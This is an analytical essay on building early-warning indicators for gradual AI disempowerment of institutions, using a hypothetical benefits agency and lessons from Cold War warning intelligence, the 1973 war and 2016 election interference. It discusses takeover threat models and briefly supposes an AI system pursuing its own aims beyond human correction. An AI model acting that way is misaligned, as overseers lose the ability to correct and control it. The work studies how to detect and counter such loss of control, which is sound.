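# Designing warning indicators for gradual AI influence over institutions

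## Gradual AI influence and what an indicator has to detect

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation a little at a time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasting it with the more familiar scenario of an abrupt AI takeover. By October 2026 it had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (2026), where one researcher calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Warning of it is difficult because each step can be sensible on its own and no single step marks the change.

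A hypothetical public agency that decides disability benefit claims shows how AI influence can grow gradually. The agency buys an AI system to draft its decision letters. At first, officers read each file, decide the claim, and correct the draft. A year later the backlog is still long, so the agency has the system rank incoming claims by how likely they are to succeed. Officers work down from the top, and the claims at the bottom get only a quick look. In the third year, the system starts putting a recommendation at the top of each file. Officers can accept it with one click, but to disagree they have to write a page of justification, and they have forty files due that day. They almost always agree. Officers still have the legal authority to decide, and every letter carries an officer's name, but if the system had recommended the opposite, most claimants would have received the opposite decision.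 Waiting times have halved, and nobody at the agency decided to give the system this much influence.

The change in that office is a change in AI influence, meaning the degree to which different AI outputs would have led the institution to act differently. Adoption is how much the institution uses AI. In the first year, adoption was already high, since every letter passed through the system, but influence was low. Most of the easily available evidence concerns adoption. For example, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports an MIT study of more than 20 companies in which employees moved into supervisory roles. A supervisor may catch every error or none, so the finding doesn't show how much influence AI has at those companies. EconoTimes describes the wider loss of human influence as a possible future, not a measured outcome.

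### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, states and cultures have, with many exceptions, served human interests tolerably well. They give two reasons. People steer these systems openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. The second, implicit tie matters more to the argument. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. A culture needs people to make it and pass it on. An institution that depends on people in these ways has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whatever its leaders want.

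AI weakens the tie between institutions and people by offering a cheaper or better substitute for human work. A firm that can do without workers has less reason to bargain with them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and that a state whose security forces run on AI depends less on the consent of the people who would otherwise serve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on their paper, calls the cultural version of this argument a great point, observing that cultures have so far had to keep their members economically productive and that this constraint lapses once AI does the work.

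Leaders who keep people involved for those people's own sake then lose ground to competitors who do not. The effect also spreads from one system to another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. The paper argues that if this continues for long enough, the loss becomes effectively irreversible, even if no AI system ever sought power. *Position*, a version that appeared as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

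The links between systems are the most important part of the argument for measurement. When people hear that automation will erode workers' economic power, they tend to answer that the state will redistribute. If they are then told that the state may stop needing its citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will hold. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares this to a shell game because each answer relies on a different system to preserve human influence. This observation about how people argue does not prove that all the safeguards fail together. It does mean that a steady indicator for one system is weak reassurance if that system's stability depends on another that nobody is monitoring.

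The process can also begin before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first face competition from teams of humans and AI assistants, whose human members may already have handed much of the judgement to the AI.

### Influence held by AI and power held by its owners

The most pointed objection to the paper, made in the notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that power would probably end up with a narrow human elite. The notes argue that even if wages vanish, some people will own the machines and receive the income. Heads of state and of AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and they would have truthful AI advisers if developers have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The notes put scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment at roughly a tenth as likely as either extreme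 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That estimate is a guess made after a couple of days' reading, in notes presented as rough. The distinction between power held by AI systems and power held by a few humans is still sound, and Kulveit and colleagues also make it.

In the benefits agency, AI outputs settle the claims whether the system is following its own learned tendencies or a minister's quiet instruction to refuse more of them. An indicator that tracks only how claims are settled cannot distinguish these cases, so it must also measure whether an identifiable person can deliberately change the outputs in the way they intend. If so, AI influence over the agency is high and that person holds the power behind it. If the agency's managers, its minister and its supplier all find that they cannot redirect the system without breaking the service, influence has passed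 to the system in the stronger sense. A claimant may be equally badly off either way, but competition law and constitutional checks bear on the first case and do little for the second.

High influence is also compatible with a good result. The same notes argue that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could serve people better than leaving them with flawed humans. Some delegations surely do, and although an indicator of influence cannot show which ones, it can help keep delegation reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation alone does not qualify. By this standard, the agency in its third year has not been permanently disempowered if it could still take its decisions back, which an evaluator can check by examining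 its staff, records and budgets.

### The vocabulary of warning

Much of the language for this task comes from military intelligence. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook based on Cynthia Grabo's decades as an American warning analyst, distinguishes an indicator, a step one expects an adversary to take before attacking, from an indication, information that the step is happening. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. When there is no adversary, an indicator is something specified in advance that should appear if the feared development is under way, and an indication is an observation that matches it. For the benefits agency, one indicator is that officers overrule the system less and less often, and a matching indication is a count showing that they overruled it in 2 percent of files last quarter, down from 15 percent.

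Grabo also distinguishes strategic from tactical warning. Strategic warning is notice that a threat is emerging, given early enough to change policy and possibly months before the event. Tactical warning is notice of a particular event, given when the attacking forces are already moving.

A baseline is the reference level against which an analyst judges change. When change is slow, the choice of baseline can determine whether an indicator detects it. Suppose the overrule rate starts at 15 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year. An alarm that sounds when the rate falls by a fifth in a single year will never sound, even though the rate is about 5 percent after ten years. If the alarm instead measures the fall from the starting rate, it sounds after three years.

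A tripwire is a threshold set in advance that should trigger a fixed response when crossed. AI developers have tried tripwires for dangerous model capabilities. The agency's tripwire might be that if officers overrule fewer than 3 percent of recommendations for two quarters in a row, one-click approval stops until an outside team has re-decided a sample of files. A false alarm is a signal given when the feared development is not happening. Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the point after which action no longer works. For the agency, that point might come when the last officers who can assess a claim unaided retire. If training replacements takes two years, a warning eighteen months before the retirements comes too late, even if it is accurate.

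Indicators differ in how much they tell. Diagnostic value is how much more likely an observation is if the feared development is real than if it is not, and it enters a simple rule:

odds after the observation = odds before it × diagnostic value

A falling overrule rate could appear because officers had stopped thinking or because the system had become good enough that there was little to overrule. If the chance of seeing it is 80 percent in the first case and 60 percent in the second, its diagnostic value is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3. An inspector who began with a 20 percent suspicion that the officers had stopped deciding (odds of 1 to 4) should then raise it to 25 percent. A test that slips known mistakes into the AI's output and counts how many the officers miss might have a diagnostic value of 7, and a bad result would raise the same suspicion to about 64 percent. These numbers are made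 up, but the difference in diagnostic value is the reason to prefer a few discriminating indicators to a long list of suggestive ones.

### Why this warning problem is hard

Grabo's definition of an indicator assumes an enemy who is preparing something. An army that means to invade has to move fuel and call up reservists, so an analyst can work backwards from the attack to the preparations. Gradual disempowerment may involve no adversary and no plan, and then analysts have no preparations to look for. They have to derive indicators from the mechanism instead, by asking what must be true inside an office before an AI output settles the outcome. Without an enemy, there may be nobody hiding the evidence, but that is not a safe assumption, because an agency that has promised the public human review has its own reasons to report that the review works.

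Gradual influence also has no date of attack, so tactical warning has no obvious counterpart and nobody knows what point lead time should be measured to. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include how to identify the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised and how to tell helpful augmentation from displacement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes up both questions for armed forces and warns that decreases in control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before authority is lost. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that because the process is slow, society will understand the problem better as it unfolds and can respond then. Which of them is right depends largely on whether someone is measuring the change, because a slow process gives people time to respond only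 if they notice it.

Open-ended monitoring also makes an indicator less credible, because officials remember false alarms. An indicator with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each quarterly check, independent of the other checks, has an 87 percent chance of giving at least one within ten years.

There is also no past case on which to calibrate the indicators. Grabo could compare hers with the crises of the Second World War and the Cold War, but no society has yet lost its influence to AI, so nobody can count how often a proposed sign preceded the loss and how often it was a false alarm. A real agency would also have to guess the diagnostic values in the example above, at least at first. Indicators could be partly calibrated on single offices, because some will have stopped making their own decisions and others will not, and an inspector can find out which. No data exist to show whether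 a sign that works for an office also works for a government or an economy.

The last difficulty is that the benefits arrive before the harms. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a scenario in which early adopters of AI do well. A trading firm beats its rivals, a politician wins elections with an AI adviser, and competitors copy them. Later, a board tries to go against its AI's advice and sees the share price fall, or an official discovers that no one understands a key service well enough to change it. An institution's ordinary performance figures, such as cost per case and waiting time, therefore improve during the period when a warning would be most useful, and the warning has to persuade the people who are enjoying the improvement.

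### The case that society will push back

All of this assumes that the process, once begun, tends to continue, which Jedlička (2026) disputes in *Why do we need social singularity?*. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress and include only feedback that reinforces the risk. They leave out the social responses that have redirected earlier technologies, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise, strike and pass laws, in ways that differ between countries. For example, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers in the United States bargained for protective rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, and expects futures that branch or reverse.

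Jedlička's critique identifies a real gap. Kulveit and colleagues ask why humans would not notice and coordinate, but they mostly explain why coordination would fail and discuss open conflict only in passing. The critique's historical examples are weaker support than they may seem. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, so it is evidence that people resist but poor evidence that resistance works. Jedlička also does not specify when a given mechanism becomes decisive, and allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for an extended period before unrest breaks out. The critique is a reason to be less confident in a smooth decline, but it gives no estimate of how much less.

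A set of indicators that tracks only signs of growing AI influence would miss half of what Jedlička describes. It should also record events that counter that influence, such as a court striking down automated refusals, a union agreement restoring review time, or an agency withdrawing a system and managing without it. It should report on each institution or country separately, because a global average could hide one that is losing control. It should also log what people did after each warning. Otherwise, a warning that provoked enough resistance to stop the process would later look like a false alarm.

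Above all, the set of indicators must be able to show that the process is not happening. Grabo treats such findings as routine, since a warning analyst judges whether or not there is a threat, and a negative report gives some assurance that someone has looked. Writing on gradual disempowerment makes negative reports hard to produce, because almost any observation can be made to fit. Officers' agreement with the system can be read as surrender, and their overruling it as a sign that the decline is at an early stage. An indicator read this way has a diagnostic value of 1, so it does not change the odds. The benefits agency would have to write down beforehand which results would count as evidence that the process is not happening, such as officers catching most planted errors or making sound decisions for a fortnight with the system switched off. If those results came in, the inspector would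 have to lower the estimate and report the change.

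## Indicator lists in Cold War warning intelligence

In about 1948, American intelligence officers began writing down the steps they expected the Soviet Union to take before starting a war, so that colleagues could watch for those steps and notice when they were absent. The Soviet blockade of Berlin that year made the work urgent. In *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, Grabo (1972) repeats a story, without vouching for it, that President Truman got so many conflicting reports and rumours that he asked who was keeping track of them. By early 1949 at least two small groups were doing so, one under the CIA and one in Army Intelligence. By the spring of 1950, before North Korea invaded the South on 25 June, both groups were gravely concerned about signs that the Communist states were preparing an attack in one or more places, but their informal reports had few readers and probably never reached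 policymakers.

Within weeks, representatives of the Army, Navy and Air Force were meeting weekly to discuss indications. The State Department, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the FBI soon joined, and in January 1951 the group became the Watch Committee. From 1954 it had a senior CIA official as permanent chairman and a full-time staff from several agencies, called the National Indications Center. Grabo was a senior researcher and writer for the committee throughout its existence. Each week the committee reported whether there was a threat of new military action that policymakers should know about, and often there was none. It looked only for military action by hostile states and left most coups and kidnappings to others, because Grabo and her colleagues feared that a staff responsible for every kind of bad news would be distracted from the most serious threats.

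The committee lasted 25 years. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* records that it ended in 1975 and that a single National Intelligence Officer for Warning eventually took over direction of the work. The government abolished that post in 2011, according to Kimmelman's *Indications and Warning Methodology for Strategic Intelligence* (2017). Warning bodies may be hard to sustain partly because their successes are hard to see. Grabo observes that nobody can usually prove a forecast averted a disaster, and that a non-event attracts no attention. A body set up to watch for slow change would have the same trouble justifying its budget, and would need to survive for longer.

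### Building the list

Grabo works backwards from the attack, drawing indicators from three sources. The first is logic and long precedent, which give the general steps a country must take before it attacks: supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order. The second is the particular country's military doctrine, since staff officers tend to do what they were trained to do. The third is what the country did in a recent crisis, which she considers just as valuable but less often available. She prefers a crisis that ended in fighting, because if it fades away, analysts can never be sure which of the moves they saw were real preparations.

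Analysts then have to turn each step into something a person could observe. "Mobilisation of manpower" is too broad, so they might break it into a dozen or more specific actions. A step stays on the list even if collectors will probably miss it, because they may happen to see it.

The early lists also sorted indicators by lead time, into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations. Most later lists dropped these categories because they misled people. In May 1968 a Soviet regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition, normally a last-minute step, more than three months before the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army completed all its preparations within a few days. Reports could also arrive weeks late, which made old events look new. The compilers removed some very slow preparations altogether, such as the start of a programme to build submarines,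 because they provided too little information about any particular war.

Grabo admits that collectors in the field were supposed to carry the list and look for the items on it, but usually just stored it in the safe. When something ominous began, they needed a precise question about their own area, and she thought short lists for particular cities might be more useful than the general one. She suggests that the analysts who write a list may benefit most from it, because they have to work out in detail how the adversary would prepare.

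Grabo's firmest rule is that ticking off items on an indicator list has never produced a warning and never will. Even a major crisis involves only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and collectors see only a fraction of those. The share of items ticked therefore does not show how likely war is. Grabo tells analysts to ask how rare each observed step is in peacetime, including in crises that ended without a war.

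This advice follows from the definition of diagnostic value. If an attacker must take a certain step, and collectors are equally likely to spot it in war preparations and in peacetime, its diagnostic value is 1 divided by the share of peaceful periods in which it also occurs. A step that occurs in one peaceful period out of 20 has a value of 20. A step that occurs in half of them has a value of 2. Four such steps have a combined value of 16, even if they are independent of one another, so together they are weaker evidence of war preparations than the single rarer step.

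Grabo's main tool for judging the whole pattern is a chronology. The analyst enters every anomaly under the date it happened, not the date it was reported, and then looks for events that began at the same time. The analyst must also test each item against several explanations: preparation for war, peace, something in between, or nothing of significance. Analysts must separate steps they know have not happened from steps they have no information about. She warns that many apparent negatives turn out to be gaps in information.

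### Capabilities, intentions and politics

An old military precept holds that intelligence should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo thinks this is sound for a field commander, who must prepare for anything the opposing force can do, but inadequate for a government, which wants to know what will happen. She also disputes the precept's assumption that capabilities are easy to measure and intentions unknowable. Analysts usually underestimated the size of a build-up, sometimes badly, and intentions could be obvious. In the spring of 1944, German commanders had no reason to doubt that the Allies would use the enormous force they had assembled in Britain. States rarely pay for a large build-up without expecting to use it, so an extraordinary increase in capability is often the best single evidence of intention.

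Military indicators dominated the lists because troops and tanks are visible, countable and expensive to move. Some military indicators, such as full national mobilisation or the release of nuclear weapons to commanders, are also unambiguous in the limited sense that they almost never occur in peacetime. Political indicators are vaguer. An item like "protracted high-level leadership meetings" could reflect a decision for war or a domestic political dispute. Shortly before the Berlin blockade, the American general Lucius Clay cabled Washington that he sensed a new tenseness in every Soviet official he dealt with but had no data to support the feeling. He was right that something was coming, but such a feeling is hard to convey to anyone who does not share it.

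Even so, Grabo concludes that warning has failed more often for lack of political perception than for lack of military evidence. By March 1950, Army Intelligence was correctly reporting that North Korea could attack the South at any time, but it undercut this warning by adding that it did not believe North Korea would do so, at least for the time being. A reader who has ruled out an attack will interpret any number of troop movements as an exercise.

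Grabo treats warning as a judgement that "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned and believe the warning enough to act. Her example is China's entry into the Korean War. On 15 November 1950 the committee that preceded the Watch Committee issued what she considers a substantial warning of major Chinese intervention. The Chinese offensive began on 26 November and came close to destroying the American and allied forces, because nobody had ordered them to halt their advance or prepare defences. In October, in the week before those forces first met Chinese soldiers, the committee had stated that China was increasingly likely to have decided against open intervention. This gave any commander who remembered the October report some reason to discount the November warning.

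### Czechoslovakia, 1968

In 1968 the communist government of Czechoslovakia was introducing reforms that Soviet leaders feared would take the country out of their control. American intelligence had extensive information about the Soviet response. On 7 and 8 May the Soviet Union mobilised some units and sent them to the border, where they stayed ready for more than three months. In June, Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, ostensibly for an exercise. American estimates of their numbers were probably too low. The main mobilisation and troop movements began after the middle of July. Moscow announced a series of exercises to explain them, but no genuine exercises were taking place.

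Analysts agreed that the crisis was grave but disagreed about where it would lead. Grabo's retrospective study describes two groups in mid-July. One believed that the Soviet Union had matured since it crushed the Hungarian revolt, and would not sacrifice its international image or its improving relations with the United States. An invasion seemed irrational to this group, so it was inclined to read troop movements as pressure on the Czechoslovak government. The other group believed that Soviet leaders would consider losing Czechoslovakia worse than any of these consequences, and was inclined to read the same movements as preparations to invade. More reports of troop movements could not settle the argument, because the Soviet Union would also have moved troops if it only meant to apply pressure.

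By about 1 August the deployments looked complete, and US intelligence concluded that Soviet forces were highly ready to invade. The two governments then reached a shaky political agreement. American analysts almost immediately began to put less emphasis on the danger, although the troops were still in place, supplies were still moving, and the Soviet high command was still inspecting its forward units. The invasion began shortly before midnight on 20 August.

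A quiet spell should have reassured analysts only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that on 1 August an analyst put the chance that the Soviet Union meant to invade at 60 percent, and thought that an invasion, if intended, was equally likely to come on any of the next 40 days. After ten days without an invasion, the analyst should have lowered that estimate only to about 53 percent.

Some important items never reached senior officials, partly because of the volume of reporting but, in Grabo's view, more because of errors of judgement. Analysts did not identify several of the invading units until after the invasion. Most seriously, they stated clearly in their reports that the Soviet Union could invade but put off judging whether it would, apparently hoping for clearer evidence if an invasion was imminent. Some policymakers later blamed the intelligence collectors, whose work Grabo considers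 outstanding.

She offers five questions that might have helped. Are the leaders committed to the objective? Could force achieve it? Do they have the forces, or are they assembling them? Have the other options run out? Is the risk tolerable? For Czechoslovakia she answers yes to all five, though she concedes that some people would dispute the fourth. For the Soviet dispute with China in 1969, which did not lead to a major war, she gives a firm yes only to the first. The difference between the two cases is encouraging, but she chose them and already knew how they had ended. The Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962 does not fit, because the leaders went ahead despite an extremely high risk. A handful of cases cannot show how often the questions would have produced a false alarm.

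### The fallacy of unambiguous warning

Some military planners have continued to hope for a final, decisive sign of impending war since the Cold War ended. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a planning session at which an officer proposed that a military plan should define "unambiguous warning". Everyone agreed, but when each officer described what would count as an unmistakable sign of impending war, the others disputed every definition. After more than 90 minutes they were no closer to agreement, and if anything their views were stronger and further apart.

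These officers used a scheme in which warning was supposed to sharpen in stages, from strategic evidence to "ambiguous" warning from military preparations, and then to "unambiguous" warning in the last days. Copple argues that a plan that depends on the last stage confuses warning with certainty. Drawing on the strategist Thomas Mahnken, Copple lists four things that must go right: collectors must observe the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, leaders must decide to act, and the action must be the right one. If each step independently succeeded 80 percent of the time, all four would succeed only about 41 percent of the time.

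Copple argues that the commanders at Pearl Harbor in 1941 had ample warning but waited for something clearer. The Navy had issued a war warning ten days earlier. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a group of aircraft approaching, and the duty officer told them it was a flight of American bombers. Copple sees Israel's surprise in 1973 as a similar failure. The warning before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a success by comparison. American and British services gave three months' notice, and field hospitals near the border confirmed it on 19 February. The same sign may not convince every government, however. The invasion still surprised France and Germany, which Copple attributes to their refusal to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

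This can be reconciled with Grabo's claim that not all indicators are ambiguous. She means that full mobilisation leaves no doubt that a country is readying its forces. Analysts can still only estimate how likely its leaders are to use them, since the leaders can change their minds.

Copple's remedy is to build plans around ambiguous warning, based on the adversary's posture and readiness. This leads to more false alarms, and some responses are too drastic to take on a warning that may be false. Grabo points out that even a correct forecast of Soviet missiles in Cuba would have been of little use to President Kennedy, who needed proof before he could confront the Soviet Union and justify doing so to the world. Copple's advice works best when the early response is modest. In Grabo's judgement, moving ships out of Pearl Harbor as a routine precaution would have saved the fleet even if nobody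 had expected the attack.

### Reasoning backwards without an enemy

Grabo's backward reasoning can be used without an enemy if it starts from the point at which people can no longer change the outcome. For the benefits agency to reach that point, at least three things would have to be true. The officers would have stopped changing the outcome of individual claims. Nobody above or outside them, such as a manager, a minister or a court, could alter what the system recommends. And the agency could not pay claims with the system switched off. If any of these is false, people can still change the result. Each condition can then be turned into something observable, as "mobilisation of manpower" was. For the third, an inspector could count the staff who have decided a claim without the system in the past year.

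The absence of a necessary condition is strong evidence against a threat. An army that has no fuel will not invade, and an agency that ran for a fortnight last month without its AI system can still do so. The presence of a necessary condition is weaker evidence, because many offices will meet one for ordinary reasons. Analysts therefore still have to ask Grabo's question about rarity for each condition.

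Two of her three sources for a list also have rough counterparts. Logic supplies the conditions. Contracts, staffing plans and budgets can replace military doctrine, since they show what an organisation is preparing to do and are often easier to obtain than war plans. The third source, a recent case that ended in the feared event, has no counterpart at the scale of a whole society.

Warning analysts inferred a hidden decision from visible preparations, and this part of the method does not transfer to gradual AI influence. Frank Denny, a director of the National Indications Center whose manuscript Grabo quotes, described three stages: the enemy decides to attack, draws up a plan, and carries it out. Analysts see fragments of the third stage, reconstruct the plan from them, and infer the decision from the plan. Denny adds that there can be no preparations for something the enemy has "no conscious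 design" of doing. Where AI influence grows through separate delegations, there may be no plan or decision for analysts to infer.

Grabo's maxim that actions flow from decisions could mislead investigators. Somebody at the benefits agency did decide to introduce one-click approval, but an investigator who traced that decision would find a manager trying to clear a backlog. An investigator looking for a plan might invent a sinister one. A more cautious investigator might conclude that there was nothing to warn about because the motive was harmless. Both would be judging the intention, but the danger lies in the combined effect of many decisions made for different reasons.

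Other techniques weaken too. Grabo treats urgency as a sign of real war preparations, but gradual delegation can happen without it. She also advises that if some units are known to be mobilising, others probably are too, because they are all following the same order. Agencies that buy the same software or face the same budget cuts may change together, but an analyst would have to establish that common cause before inferring a change in one agency from a change in another. The rule that removed submarine programmes from the lists would remove almost every indicator of AI influence, because nearly all the relevant changes are slow. It would make more sense to sort these indicators by how long each change would take to undo. The loss of trained staff, which might take two years to reverse, would then get attention before a software setting that someone could change in an afternoon.

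More recent methods have the same difficulty. Kimmelman, adapting indicators from US Army special operations to homeland security, asks analysts to record an actor's motive, conditions, opportunity, triggers and trajectory. An analyst at the agency could describe the conditions and the trajectory, but there would be no single actor whose motive they could record. The older inference becomes useful again if someone is hiding something, for example if an official conceals that human review has collapsed or an AI system pursues its own aims. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted the method for the AI case in 2026.

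Grabo thought that estimating capabilities and preparing for them was too narrow a precept for governments, but it fits AI influence rather well because there is no intention to find. Here it means estimating what the institution and its people are still able to do, and preparing for that. The political judgement she insisted on is still needed. A manager who regards the system as a mere tool will see each new delegation as an efficiency, much as analysts in 1968 saw troop movements as pressure. Someone already convinced that humans are losing control will make the opposite mistake with the same evidence. A longer list of indicators is unlikely to persuade either of them, so the agency should agree beforehand on a response modest enough to begin while they still disagree, such as giving officers an extra half hour on a random sample of files.

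## Why warnings failed in 1973 and 2016

Many surprise attacks have succeeded against governments that already had evidence of them, and scholars disagree about where warning usually fails. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) argued that analysts had information pointing to the attack, which she called signals, but could not distinguish it from irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers deciphered a message from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu to report where warships lay in the harbour. In hindsight the message looks like preparation for an air raid, but at the time it was one of many Japanese enquiries about ports, and much of the other evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, where Japan also attacked.

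Richard Betts doubted that better sorting would solve the problem. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that the leaders who receive warnings make the crucial mistakes most often, analysts sometimes, and the people who collect intelligence seldom. Reforms also tend to replace one kind of error with another. If analysts must always report the worst case, leaders get so many alarms that they stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate, colleagues learn to treat the objections as a ritual. Betts concluded that some failures are inevitable. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after the 1973 war, and the unit still existed when Hamas surprised the country in October 2023. Nobody knows how many errors it prevented in between.

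In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl replied by studying successes as well as failures. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway. They had the garrison report a broken water plant, and soon read a Japanese message saying AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers and had his aircraft carriers waiting. Dahl found that general warnings are often available before an attack but rarely lead anyone to act, and that attacks fail when the warning is specific and leaders are receptive.

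If Dahl is right, gradual AI influence is hard to warn about effectively, because it tends to produce general warnings. Israel in 1973 and the United States in 2016 had both general and specific warnings, and they failed in different ways.

### Israel's assumption about Egypt

Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. It held both with a small standing army and depended on reservists to fight any large war. Its plans assumed it would have about 48 hours' notice to call them up.

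Israeli military intelligence believed that it would get this notice, and that war was unlikely for some time anyway. It reasoned that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike airfields deep inside Israel and missiles that could deter Israel from bombing Egyptian cities. It also reasoned that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called these two beliefs "the Concept".

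The Concept had good evidence behind it. Israel's excellent sources on Egyptian military thinking had reported that Egypt's leaders held this view. Then Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, changed his mind. In October 1972 he told his generals that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had. The new plan was for a smaller war than the reconquest of the Sinai on which the Concept was based. Egypt would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land a few miles deep, and use the shock to restart diplomacy. Ground-based missiles could protect troops that close to the canal from Israeli aircraft, so Egypt no longer needed the long-range bombers.

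In the weeks before the attack, Israeli analysts found an innocent explanation for almost everything they saw. Syria massed troops near the Golan, and on 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that the troops were in position to attack. Analysts thought Syria was nervous because Israel had shot down about a dozen of its aircraft on 13 September. Egypt moved troops and bridging equipment up to the canal, and analysts attributed this to an annual exercise. A junior intelligence officer in the south, Benjamin Siman-Tov, wrote two papers arguing that the exercise might be cover for a real attack, but his superior did not pass them on. On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which was much harder to explain. On 5 October military intelligence reported that Egypt's deployment looked like preparation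 for an attack, but still judged war improbable because it saw no change in how Egypt viewed the balance of forces.

Certainty about an assumption can outweigh much of the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that one analyst is sure of the Concept and puts the chance of war at 1 percent. Four independent indications arrive, each twice as likely before a war as at other times. Together they multiply the odds by 16, raising the chance of war to about 14 percent. A second analyst sees a 20 percent chance that the Concept is out of date, and a 30 percent chance of war if it is. This analyst starts at about 7 percent and reaches 54 percent after the same four indications. Both calculate correctly, and their estimates differ only because the second analyst doubts the assumption.

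Some of the reassurance was also unsound. Israel had secret listening devices that might have detected Egypt's preparations for war. Uri Bar-Joseph argues in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, kept them switched off during the critical days, while the defence minister and the army's chief of staff believed they were on and had detected nothing.

### The alarm in May and the warning in October

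Egypt had already moved forces towards the canal that spring, and a well-placed source had reported that it would attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, was less sure and put the army on an alert that lasted into August. Estimates of the alert's cost range from about ten million dollars to several times that.

No attack came, which created a cry-wolf problem. Another expensive alert became harder to justify, and Zeira's reputation grew, so leaders gave more weight to his judgment in October, when he was wrong. Historians still disagree about whether Sadat was bluffing in May or had planned to attack and postponed it. If he postponed it, the alarm was wrong only about the date.

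The downsides of acting mattered in October 1973 too. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) notes that Israeli leaders did receive warning but were reluctant to mobilise, partly because it would hurt the economy and partly because it might push Egypt and Syria towards war. The fear of provoking war is specific to dealing with an adversary, but a concern like the economic one arises whenever an institution must give up something useful to act on a warning.

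A specific tactical warning arrived in the early hours of 6 October. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian with access to Sadat's inner circle, had told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that war would start that day, towards evening. Meir approved a large mobilisation that morning but refused a pre-emptive air strike because she feared the United States would blame Israel for the war. The attack began at about two in the afternoon, hours earlier than Marwan had said and long before most reservists could reach the front. Israel recovered and pushed both armies back, but lost more than 2,500 soldiers.

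These last hours qualify Dahl's argument. The warning specified the day and the attackers, and the prime minister was receptive by then, but Israel needed two days' notice and had about ten hours.

### Who knew what in 2016

Russia interfered in the 2016 US presidential election by trying to change what Americans believed. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence stole emails from the Democratic Party and passed them on for publication, while people in Russia posed as Americans on social media. Russian hackers also probed state election systems. Individual parts of the operation could pass for something ordinary, such as spying or political argument. In this way the operation resembles gradual AI influence more than a tank attack does, although a government still directed it and had a deadline, election day on 8 November.

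Ikani proposes grading a warning on three dimensions instead of calling it a success or a failure. The analytical dimension is how accurately and how early analysts understood the threat. The process dimension is whether the warning reached the right people in time. The political dimension is whether those people considered it on its merits. Each dimension gets one of five grades, from full success to complete failure. For full success overall, decision-makers must receive the warning while it is still useful, be receptive to it, understand what outcome it concerns, and know that they are responsible for responding. Disaster may follow even a successful warning, as it did after the American warning about Ukraine in 2022.

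In the 2016 case, the first evidence came early. Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of a Russian hacking group known as Cozy Bear in 2014 and had access to a security camera in the group's corridor. In 2015 it alerted the US National Security Agency, which told the FBI that summer. In September an FBI agent telephoned the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the Democratic Party's governing body, and asked for its cybersecurity team. It didn't have one, so the operator transferred the call to the help desk. The agent later reached an employee and explained that a group linked to Russia was in the DNC's network. The employee doubted that the caller was really from the FBI and wrote a brief memo that alarmed nobody. The FBI also warned that a DNC computer was sending information back to Russia, but that warning did not reach the party's leaders either. The DNC began to cooperate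 fully only in June 2016.

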